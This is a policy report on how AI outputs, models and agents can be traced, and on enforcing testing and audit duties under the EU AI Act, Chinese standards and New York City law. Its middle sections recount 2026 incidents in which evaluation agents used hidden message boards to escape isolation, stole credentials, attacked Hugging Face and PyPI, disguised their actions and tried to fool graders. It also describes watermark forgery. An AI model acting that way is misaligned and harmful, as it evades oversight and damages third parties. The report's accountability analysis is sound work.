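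The assumptions seem reasonable for essays and pictures, but a legal mandate could still be useful, because most people who use a chatbot have no reason to run hundreds of small edits on its answer. Marking works for this ordinary use, and it can do so at scale. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of Google's SynthID text watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, which found no loss of quality that users noticed. Marking could therefore help a lot if a law aims to tell the public which of the things they see are machine-made. It would do very little to help catch professional fraudsters, who can in any case use an open-weight model and delete the watermarking step from the code.

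Forgery is the more serious problem in court. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) spent less than $50 querying a watermarked model and learned enough about the watermark to forge it on other text more than 80% of the time. Someone could use this technique to make a libellous article look like the output of a particular company's model. Keeping the detector private makes it harder for forgers to test their attempts, but then only the developer, who may be the defendant, can check for the watermark.

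A regulator can still enforce a duty to mark despite these weaknesses, because it can test fresh outputs before anyone has had a chance to tamper with them. A court deciding where one disputed text came from can treat a high score on a long text as useful corroboration, but a low score proves almost nothing.

### Which model a model came from

Tests of whether one model was derived from another can be much more conclusive if the investigator has both models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

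The strongest tests of whether one model was copied from another rely on the fact that the internal units of a neural network have no natural order. If a developer swaps unit 5 and unit 900 in a layer, along with all their connections, the model behaves exactly as before. There is therefore no reason for two models trained separately, from separate random starting points, to have matching units in the same places. If a company copies another's weights and trains them further, most of the units will stay where they were.

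An investigator can test whether two models are independent, with a known error rate. The investigator measures how similar the models are, unit by unit, then shuffles one model's units at random 999 times, measuring the similarity again each time. If the models are independent, the original order is one of 1,000 equally likely orders, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring highest. This holds whatever data either company used. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, applied tests of this type to all 210 pairs from 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair, even where one model had been trained much further.

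A thief who knows about the test can evade it by shuffling the model's units. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that first pairs units that respond alike. This undoes the shuffling and also lets the test work when the architecture has changed. They used it to identify which parts of Llama 3.1-8B Meta kept when cutting that model down to make Llama 3.2-3B. The second test has no exact error rate, although in their experiments its scores behaved as if it had one. American federal courts consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence, so a defendant's lawyers would surely challenge the test on this point.

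A false-match rate of one in 1,000 may be acceptable for checking one accused start-up but far too high for a general search. A regulator that compared 10,000 models on a download site with 100 well-known ones would make a million comparisons and should expect about 1,000 false matches. It would need a rate closer to one in a billion.

The suspect model is often available only through a chat window. A developer can prepare for this by planting a fingerprint, which means training its own model to give a particular odd answer to a secret question. If an unrelated model would give that answer once in 1,000 tries, the chance of it answering five such questions correctly is one in 10^15, assuming the questions are independent. The developer must prove that it chose the questions beforehand, perhaps by depositing them with a notary. Otherwise it could question the suspect model first and then falsely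 claim the answers as its fingerprint. Further training can erase a fingerprint, and whoever hosts the suspect model can block the questions if they learn them.

Neither weight comparison nor a planted fingerprint reliably detects distillation, in which a company trains a new model on an existing model's answers. The new model starts from its own random weights, so a weight comparison will correctly show that the two models' weights are independent, even though the company may have copied much of what made the first model valuable.

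Two models can have a high similarity score even if neither was copied from the other, as a dispute over two Chinese models suggests. In July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-14B. The group measured the spread of the weights in the attention parts of each layer and reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied training Pangu on top of another company's model, though it acknowledged using some open-source code under licence. Critics then ran the same comparison on pairs of models that nobody had accused of copying and reported correlations above 0.8.

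A correlation of 0.927 can't be turned into an error rate without knowing how often unrelated models of this kind score that high, and few such models exist to compare. Huawei's own records would be far better evidence. If the company trained Pangu from scratch, the model's earliest saved versions should look like random numbers, and later ones should show it gradually learning. A regulator with the right powers could demand those files, though an outsider can't. The regulator would also need such files to determine how much a company had changed a model it admits to borrowing, because an independence test shows only that one model descends from another.

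### Identifiers, credentials and logs

An agent that cooperates is fairly easy to trace. Suppose a company's purchasing agent orders 400 chairs from a supplier's website. The company attaches an agent identifier to the agent's requests, which is a name or number signed with a private key so that the supplier can check who sent them. A delegated credential shows whose authority the agent is using. In this case it is a digital token, issued in place of the purchasing manager's password, that names both the manager and the agent, caps each order at £20,000 and expires that evening. Both sides log the order and the token, and the company also logs the agent's instructions. If the manager later denies ordering the chairs, the supplier can produce the token and the company can look up the agent's run in its logs.

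All three tools depend on people behaving responsibly. An agent can leave out its identifier, and a website that allows anonymous human visitors will probably let it in. An agent using a stolen credential looks like the person it was stolen from. The operator keeps the logs and may delete them or never read them.

### How investigators traced the 2026 intrusions

In July 2026 investigators had to trace agents that were actively trying to get around the rules. OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent internal research model, on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents find and exploit software flaws. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They left messages as directory names in Artifactory, the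 store from which they installed software packages. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. It uses a language model to sort real warnings from the daily noise in its security data, and this system flagged the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, announced that an autonomous agent system had broken in. The company had logged more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and could say what the agents had done and which credentials they had touched, but it didn't know which model was behind them, or even whether it was commercial or open-weight.

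Some of the best evidence came from a third party's computer. The agents had taken over a test application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' own logs from that base while it was fighting off the attack. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which combines those logs with the company's platform records to reconstruct about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence was full of attack code. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. A public investigator would need a similar arrangement in place beforehand.

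OpenAI's technical report describes how its investigation and Hugging Face's were connected. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. This was a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI saw no connection with Hugging Face at the time. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside storage account that the agents had been using. They contacted Hugging Face again and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials because the attacker had taken them. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account, and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, in its own investigation.

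Two companies' separate records contained the same stolen credentials, storage account and server name. A court would need little more evidence to conclude that the attack came from OpenAI's machines. But OpenAI started looking only because its agents had also attacked OpenAI itself, and the match came to light because OpenAI called the victim, which an operator who had launched the attack on purpose would not have done.

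The trace could have begun weeks earlier. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and that staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board. Staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. A team inside the company had seen an agent using such a board a month earlier. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory on 4 July, causing an outage, and that OpenAI deleted the messages during the clean-up. Nobody there knew yet that the messages would matter to an investigation. Ordinary repairs can destroy evidence, which is a reason for a law to require companies to keep copies.

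Stolen credentials made it harder to tell from the records who had acted. One agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, checked that they worked and posted them for the other agents. A log entry under one of those names would have pointed to an innocent customer. Other agents forged access tokens with stolen signing keys, and responders at OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. In a separate run on 19 July, agents powered by a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. It is hard to tell which agent caused which damage when one finds the password, another works out the technique and a third carries it out. This matters less legally here, because OpenAI was running all the agents.

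METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, independently checked the agents' behaviour over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, far too much to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised what it did, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. An inspector should ask for logs that the agent could not write to.

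Hugging Face and METR also drew different conclusions about the agents' motive from the records they had. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR, which could read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. The victim's logs were enough to establish what the agents did but were poor evidence of why they did it.

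By contrast, Anthropic found its intrusions itself and told the victims. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began searching its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, found the three incidents by the next day, and notified the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had noticed nothing, although one had lost credentials and several hundred rows of a production database were exposed in the most serious case. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. The first search missed the fourth incident, which happened in January and which nobody found for about seven months.

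In one of these cases, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. The defence worked reasonably well even though nobody knew where the package came from. Tracing it to Claude required Anthropic's transcripts and the company's decision to search them. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another case, from its own testing. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

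In all of these cases, either the developer or the tester had detailed records and chose to come forward. It would be harder to trace an agent that a criminal runs on an open-weight model, on rented servers and without logs. The Hugging Face disclosure of 16 July shows roughly what the victim would have, which is a detailed list of actions without a named source.

### From the trace to a responsible party

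A complete causal trace links an action to a run, the run to a model and the model to an operator, but legal responsibility also depends on what the law required of that operator and, for many offences, on what somebody intended.

Schneier asks why the authorities haven't charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and how the case differs from the Morris worm. In 1988 a student, Robert Morris, released a program that spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended to enter other people's computers without authorisation, and it didn't matter whether he had intended the damage. The obvious difference is that the agents picked Hugging Face as a target themselves, and no human at OpenAI is known to have intended any access to it. A prosecutor could show that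 OpenAI intended to run agents trained to hack, but that isn't the same as intending them to hack Hugging Face, and even gross carelessness doesn't count as intent.

A negligence claim looks more promising, since it depends on what the company should have foreseen. The alert of 27 June would be important evidence. OpenAI concedes in its report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Sabin reports that in August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed the company and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve its documents. Those documents matter more for establishing fault than any further reconstruction of the attack.

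*Operational Agency* addresses the worry that companies will avoid responsibility by pointing to the autonomy of their systems. Like a dog, an AI system can't be a defendant, and the law normally looks to the owner. But suppose a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy masses of copyrighted material. The user never asked for copying, the developer supplied a general tool, and each can say that the machine made the decision. The paper proposes that courts examine how the system operates as evidence about the people behind it. Its pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its ability to predict consequences for foresight, and its safeguards for the developer's care.

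The part about safeguards seems sound, because engineers choose safeguards and leave records of their choices. OpenAI trained its research model for persistence and for working with other agents, and later found that training had sometimes rewarded models for breaking out of bounds. A court could ask what a careful developer would have done about that. Using a model's goals as a proxy for human intent is more doubtful, because even the developer may misread them. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, since Claude had apparently believed that its targets were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that explanation after further experiments. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The company now says it should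 not have made such strong claims from Claude's written reasoning alone, and a jury would have even less evidence to judge by.

Responsibility can also be divided. Anthropic ran the models, but an outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments, and a misunderstanding between the two left the internet connection open. The transcripts show what Claude did through that connection, but a court would need the contract and the emails to determine which company had agreed to check it. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which is a sensible way to prevent a repeat but doesn't determine who should pay.

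A legislature can avoid much of this argument by requiring whoever operates an agent to contain it during tests, keep logs the agent can't alter, and report any break-in promptly. The authority would then have to prove who was running the agent and that they failed to meet a duty, without having to prove that anyone meant the agent to attack or what the agent believed at the time. Existing records would probably show who was running the agents in the 2026 intrusions.

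## What have binding testing duties in the EU and China made enforceable?

The European Union and China both require AI developers to test their models, but at different times and against different standards. A European provider decides when a model is ready for release, and the Commission can examine the testing afterwards. In China, the provider of a public chatbot must register it before launch, and registration depends on a test with fixed numbers of questions and fixed pass marks.

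### Who owes the duty in Europe

Article 51 of the AI Act determines which general-purpose models carry systemic risk. Providers of those models owe the testing duty in Article 55. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", roughly those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts.

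By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, while training one with 400 billion parameters on the same text takes 3.6 × 10^25, which is above it.

The provider calculates this total itself, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. An inspector with the company's hardware logs could check the total far more easily than a claim about safety. But in November 2026, several campaign groups and researchers complained in an open letter that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including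 those about computing power.

Many of these providers are outside the EU. The Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A foreign provider must also appoint an authorised representative in Europe, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). Under Article 54, the representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. The Commission therefore has a contact in Europe but may not be able to collect a fine there, because Article 101 provides for fines on the provider and not on the representative. A foreign company with no European assets could ignore a fine, so the Commission's leverage would be the threat of taking the model off the European market.

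### Turning a vague duty into steps

Two phrases in Article 55 of the AI Act matter as much for enforcement as "state of the art". Providers must test "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks", so testing only for rude language would not count. They must also assess risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, as well as from its sale and use. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of these risks, including cyberattacks, nuclear and biological incidents, and AI that people can no longer control.

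The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives engineers the extra detail they need. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, a provider first writes a framework stating which risks it will examine and how much risk it will accept. For a model that is good at finding software flaws, the framework might rule out releasing any version that can break into a well-defended network unaided.

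The provider then works out how the model could cause harm and evaluates the model. The evaluators must try to bring out its full abilities, as a determined attacker would, and they need suitable skills, access, computing power and time. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, while METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1.

Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless it is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or the provider searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through an open call, and found none. In the second case, the provider must allow for the extra uncertainty. The provider compares all the results with its own criteria, adds safeguards if the risk is too high, and sends the AI Office a report on the model. After release, it must keep monitoring the model and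 report serious incidents within days.

An inspector can check much of this from records, including whether the company published an open call and which version of the model the outsiders received. The weakness is that each company sets its own limit on acceptable risk. The AI Office can catch a company that exceeds its limit, but it has a much harder case against one whose limit was too lax.

Signing the Code is voluntary. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories and names Meta as the most prominent developer that did not sign. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with Article 55. A provider that follows neither the Code nor an official European standard has to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission's guidelines suggest that such a provider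 compare its measures with the Code's and explain the differences. Christoph adds that the provider can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

This makes the Code close to binding in practice. It also shifts some of the work of proof to companies that have not signed, such as Meta. If Meta cannot explain how it tested a model, it has a problem even before anyone shows that the testing was bad. With a signatory, the Commission is more likely to have to find the flaw itself.

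### From a question to a fine

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. Under Article 101, a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, the same maximum as for breaking the testing duty. A false answer is much easier to prove than a poor test. If a company states that outside evaluators had a version without safeguards and the access agreement shows that they didn't, officials can prove the statement false just by comparing the two documents.

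Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the documents are not enough or when it is investigating a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on, and for the ability to inspect and change the state of the system during a test. This access can match or exceed that of the provider's own employees.

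These powers would solve several of the problems outside testers have met. SecureBio needed OpenAI to supply a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without classifiers to see that the model had almost stopped refusing certain biology requests. The Commission can insist on such a version. It can also make the provider switch off any logging of what the officials do, so the company can't train its model on their questions. Testers with the weights can also look for signs of evaluation awareness inside the model, though no one can reliably rule it out.

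Article 93 covers corrective measures. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, which concern documentation, copyright and representatives. Oddly, Article 55 is not on the list. For a model with systemic risk, the Commission can request safeguards only after its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

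If a provider has skipped its adversarial tests and the Commission has not yet evaluated the model, the Commission can fine the provider or threaten to restrict the model, but Article 93 does not directly let it order the missing tests. It would probably get them through a negotiated settlement. If a provider offers during talks with the AI Office to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where many cases end in such commitments.

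If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures based on a provisional finding, before it opens a case. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. A provider that received such an order might well ask the Court of Justice whether a procedural regulation can create such a strong power.

An ordinary fine takes longer. The Commission has to send the provider its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a response and let the provider's lawyers see the file. The Court can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, and its investigative steps interrupt that period. A slow investigation can therefore still lead to a fine if the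 company's records survive.

### The first four months of enforcement

The EU's testing duty took effect in August 2025, but for the first year nobody could punish a breach. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, explains that the Commission could investigate, order corrections and impose fines only from 2 August 2026. The AI Office also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers inside AI companies.

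The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, who represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. According to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, officials asked how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get, what happens to the evaluators' recommendations, and how companies monitor a model after release. If a company fails to answer, the Commission can send a second request, and a fine can follow.

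In the autumn the European Commission examined the summer's intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews. On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on loss of control and on whether people can still monitor new models. By late November, Uuk writes, the Commission had also asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, which places in the EU they had affected and how each company had changed its risk assessment and security.

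On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), published on 6 December, reports that a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. So far the Commission has shown that it can make developers answer questions about their testing, but it has not had to prove that any testing was inadequate.

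Fining an AI developer could take years. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened a case against X within months of the rules taking effect in August 2023. Christoph notes that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission issued its first fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025, two years after opening that case. Christoph also warns that the AI Office has fewer staff than the platform team had. An AI developer may replace its best model several times in two years, so a fine would probably punish inadequate testing of a model that few people still use. The fine could still deter the company from testing its next model poorly, but only an early order would protect the people using the current one.

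### Does the research exemption cover a failed test?

The agents broke out during internal tests, when OpenAI and Anthropic may not have owed any duty under the Act. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and Article 2(8) takes such work out of the scope of the whole Act. Constantin reports that lawyers rely on this exemption to argue that the Act did not cover the testing. They also have a reasonable policy argument, since developers need to experiment on a model before they can know its risks, and a law that regulated every experiment could discourage the testing it is meant to encourage.

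The people familiar with the Commission's plans whom Stanciuc cites take the opposite view, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The wording partly supports them, because Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development. Under Recital 114, providers should also evaluate models "in particular prior to" their first release, so a duty to test that began only at release would make little sense.

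Article 2(8) also has an exception of its own, for "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a trial outside a laboratory or simulation in order to gather data. The agent that broke into Hugging Face did act in the real world, but neither company meant to conduct a trial there, so the exception fits a planned field trial much better than this escape.

Part of the dispute may depend on when each model went on the market. Both provisions protect a model only until then, so a company that was already selling a model in the EU when it ran the test can't rely on them for that model. OpenAI was running two models when its agents attacked Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, and the provisions could protect one but not the other. The rules may apply even to an internal model, because the European Commission's FAQ extends them to models "used for internal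 processes essential for providing a product or service". A research model that also writes the code behind a commercial chatbot might meet that description.

The most sensible reading is that a provider releasing a model would have to show that it had dealt with the risks of developing it, including any escape during testing. Developers would remain free to experiment, and the Commission would still have a case over most commercial models. The duty would not cover a model that the company never releases, however dangerous, and the exemption's defenders are probably right that the present text exempts such a model. If legislators want to cover unreleased models, they should require developers to contain their models, whatever they plan to do with them.

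### Ways round the duty

Research is only one way a developer could escape Article 55. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, search the Act for weaknesses as a red team would search a model. They borrow the word "avoision" for conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, and sort it into three tiers. A firm can keep its activity outside the Act's scope, claim an exemption, or arrange to fall into a category with lighter duties.

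A developer of a very capable model could avoid some or all of the EU's duties in three ways. It could decline to offer the model in Europe, which would keep it outside the scope. It could claim the exemption for experimental models even while hundreds of its staff use the model every day. It could also stop training at 9.9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold for the stricter category. The Commission can put such a model in the stricter category anyway, but it would first need evidence of what the model can do.

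A company that modifies another developer's model has even more room to avoid testing duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, it normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If the original took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, a third is 1.2 × 10^25, so the modifier could use 10^25 operations, the Act's threshold for systemic risk, and owe no testing duty of its own. The one-third threshold is easy to apply and spares thousands of small firms a duty they could not meet. But it measures computing power rather than danger, and a much smaller modification can remove a model's safeguards.

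Some of these moves also have honest explanations. A company may train a smaller model because it is cheaper to run, or delay a European launch because the translation isn't ready. An investigator would need internal emails or plans to tell avoidance from ordinary business, and even avoidance would often be lawful.

### China's test before launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and apply to services for the public in mainland China. If a service has what the Measures call public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. Companies that only build an application on a registered model go through a lighter local procedure.

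China's cybersecurity standards committee published the numbers in February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, kept the scheme and has applied since November 2025. The provider prepares three banks of questions and draws a sample from each.

| What the questions test | Minimum bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
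| Whether the model refuses what it should | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers what it should | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The first bank must cover 31 listed risks, ranging from inciting subversion of state power to discrimination, breaches of business ethics and violations of privacy. The third bank exists because a model could pass the second by refusing every question. It includes harmless questions about sensitive subjects, such as China's political system and history, that the model must be willing to answer.

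The "T" in the standard's name marks it as recommended, so it is formally soft law. But providers need to meet it because the authorities use it when deciding on registration. The US cybersecurity framework, which NIST published as voluntary guidance, gained force in a similar way, through other agencies' decisions.

The provider can run the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. Under the 2024 document, a provider that assesses itself must have three people sign the report: its legal representative, the manager responsible for the whole assessment and the person responsible for its legal part. The authorities therefore know who signed if the figures turn out to be false. These signatures may deter more than a corporate fine, because the signatories risk their own careers.

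Officials then test the service too. The provider applies to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. That branch examines the service before the national office takes over. In July 2024 the *Financial Times* described officials putting batches of questions to companies' models. An employee of one AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that the company's model had failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company asked its peers what to change and passed on its second attempt. The process took months.

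In China, a provider that fails the required testing cannot lawfully open its service to the public. Each month of delay costs money for a company that has already paid for training, and the regulator doesn't have to calculate or collect a fine. The regulator also doesn't have to search for offenders, because an unregistered public chatbot is visible to anyone who uses it, and it can order the chatbot's suspension. It can also act against foreign providers without a Chinese office, because the Measures let it have their services blocked. By the end of March 2025, the authorities had registered 346 services.

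### How much a pass mark proves

A sample of 1,000 is large enough to separate good models from bad ones on the questions in the bank. The provider passes the first test with up to 100 unacceptable answers. If each answer is an independent draw, a model that gives unacceptable answers 8% of the time has about a 99% chance of passing, and one that does so 12% of the time has about a 3% chance. Chance affects the result much only when the true rate is close to the 10% limit. At a true rate of 11%, the model has about a 17% chance of passing.

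A company can improve those odds by testing repeatedly and reporting its best result. The model with an 11% rate has about a 60% chance of passing at least once in five tests that use independent sets of questions. The company also writes the questions and can train the model on them. An official who uses new questions removes both advantages, so the government's own test is a much better check than the figures in the report.

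Even an honest pass is weak evidence that a model would withstand a determined attacker. A model that gives unacceptable answers to one question in ten fails often even when nobody is trying to trick it. In January 2025 Cisco, an American technology company, tested R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with 50 harmful prompts from a public benchmark and reported that all of them succeeded. DeepSeek was already offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. Cisco's test isn't directly comparable with testing under the Chinese standard, because the public service has filters that Cisco may have bypassed, and the standard gives little weight to many of the harms covered by the prompts.

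The standard's larger limitation is its choice of risks. Officials can use it to prove that a chatbot gives politically unacceptable answers too often. It sets no pass mark for tests of whether an agent can break into a company's network or whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon. Officials could add such tests, but they would first have to decide what score is safe enough.

### What an official can prove under each system

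The two systems make different facts easy to establish.

| What an official wants to prove | In the EU | In China |
|---|---|---|
| The provider ran no test | Needs company records or a whistleblower | Missing registration is visible from outside |
| The test was too small | No fixed minimum in the Act | Count the questions |
| The test was poorly designed | Needs experts on the state of the art | Hard to prove, but officials can use their own questions |
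| The model performed badly | Commission can evaluate it, but has no pass mark | Score the answers |
| The model has a dangerous capability | Commission can test with safeguards off | Outside the standard's pass marks |
| A model escaped during internal research | Disputed | Outside the Interim Measures |

The two laws are more alike on the last row than they appear. China's Measures exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. If a Chinese laboratory's unreleased agents broke into another company, the laboratory could face investigation under the law on hacking, but it would not have breached the duty to test and register.

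Timing accounts for much of the difference in the other rows. A Chinese provider wants permission to release its model, so it has a strong incentive to produce records quickly and in the form officials prefer, whereas a European provider already has its model on the market and usually benefits from delay. The EU could create a similar incentive without setting a pass mark for safety. For example, it could require the model report some weeks before release and treat a report without the test logs as not filed. Officials could then check for missing documents, which they can do in days, and leave disputes about quality for later.

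Part of the Chinese system's strength comes from the regulator rarely having to prove anything, and that is harder to copy. The Hangzhou company had to guess why its model had failed. The Commission must give its reasons, hear the provider's reply and defend its decision in court. The same would apply if it refused permission for a launch, so to win in court it would still have to show why the provider's testing fell short.

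## What have US state and city laws shown about enforcing audits and disclosures?

American states and cities have mostly chosen lighter rules than the EU's duty to test or China's pass marks. They require a company to publish or commission a document, and penalize it if it fails to do so or if the document is false. In principle, an official only has to prove one of those two things. New York City has used this approach the longest, through a law on software that helps employers choose whom to hire.

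### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen candidates with an automated tool to have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8 (40% divided by 50%). US officials treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can report a ratio far below 0.8 and still comply.

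In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

Nobody can tell whether about 95% of these employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two shops could buy the same software to rank similar applicants, and only one would need an audit if its manager treated the ranking as the most important factor while the other shop's manager treated it as one of several. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of a tool is covered, and an outsider can't see how a manager weighs a ranking.

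Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". An employer with no published audit may have no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have run an audit and not published it. The investigators could count the employers that complied but not the ones that broke the law. City officials have the same problem unless they can get information from inside the company.

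An employer with poor audit results also has a reason not to publish them, because a ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes the researchers' suggestion that lawyers may therefore consider breaking Local Law 144 less risky than publishing such evidence. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, but the law doesn't specify whether a violation is one tool, one job posting or one applicant. Failing to publish one tool's audit for a year would cost up to $547,500 if it counts as a single violation, and up to $54.75 million if it counts once for each of 100 job postings.

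The audits that employers did publish were hard to collect. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered every one they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. This took hundreds of hours because they knew of no public collection kept by the city. Some employers and auditors had also posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the previous year's figures.

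Many audits also lacked data on applicants who hadn't stated their sex or race, which can greatly change the result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.84. Another 40 applicants didn't state their sex, and the tool rejected them all. If all 40 were women, the true ratio is 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues found that, because of missing data, the true ratio could often be below 0.8 even when the reported ratio wasn't.

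### What the Comptroller found

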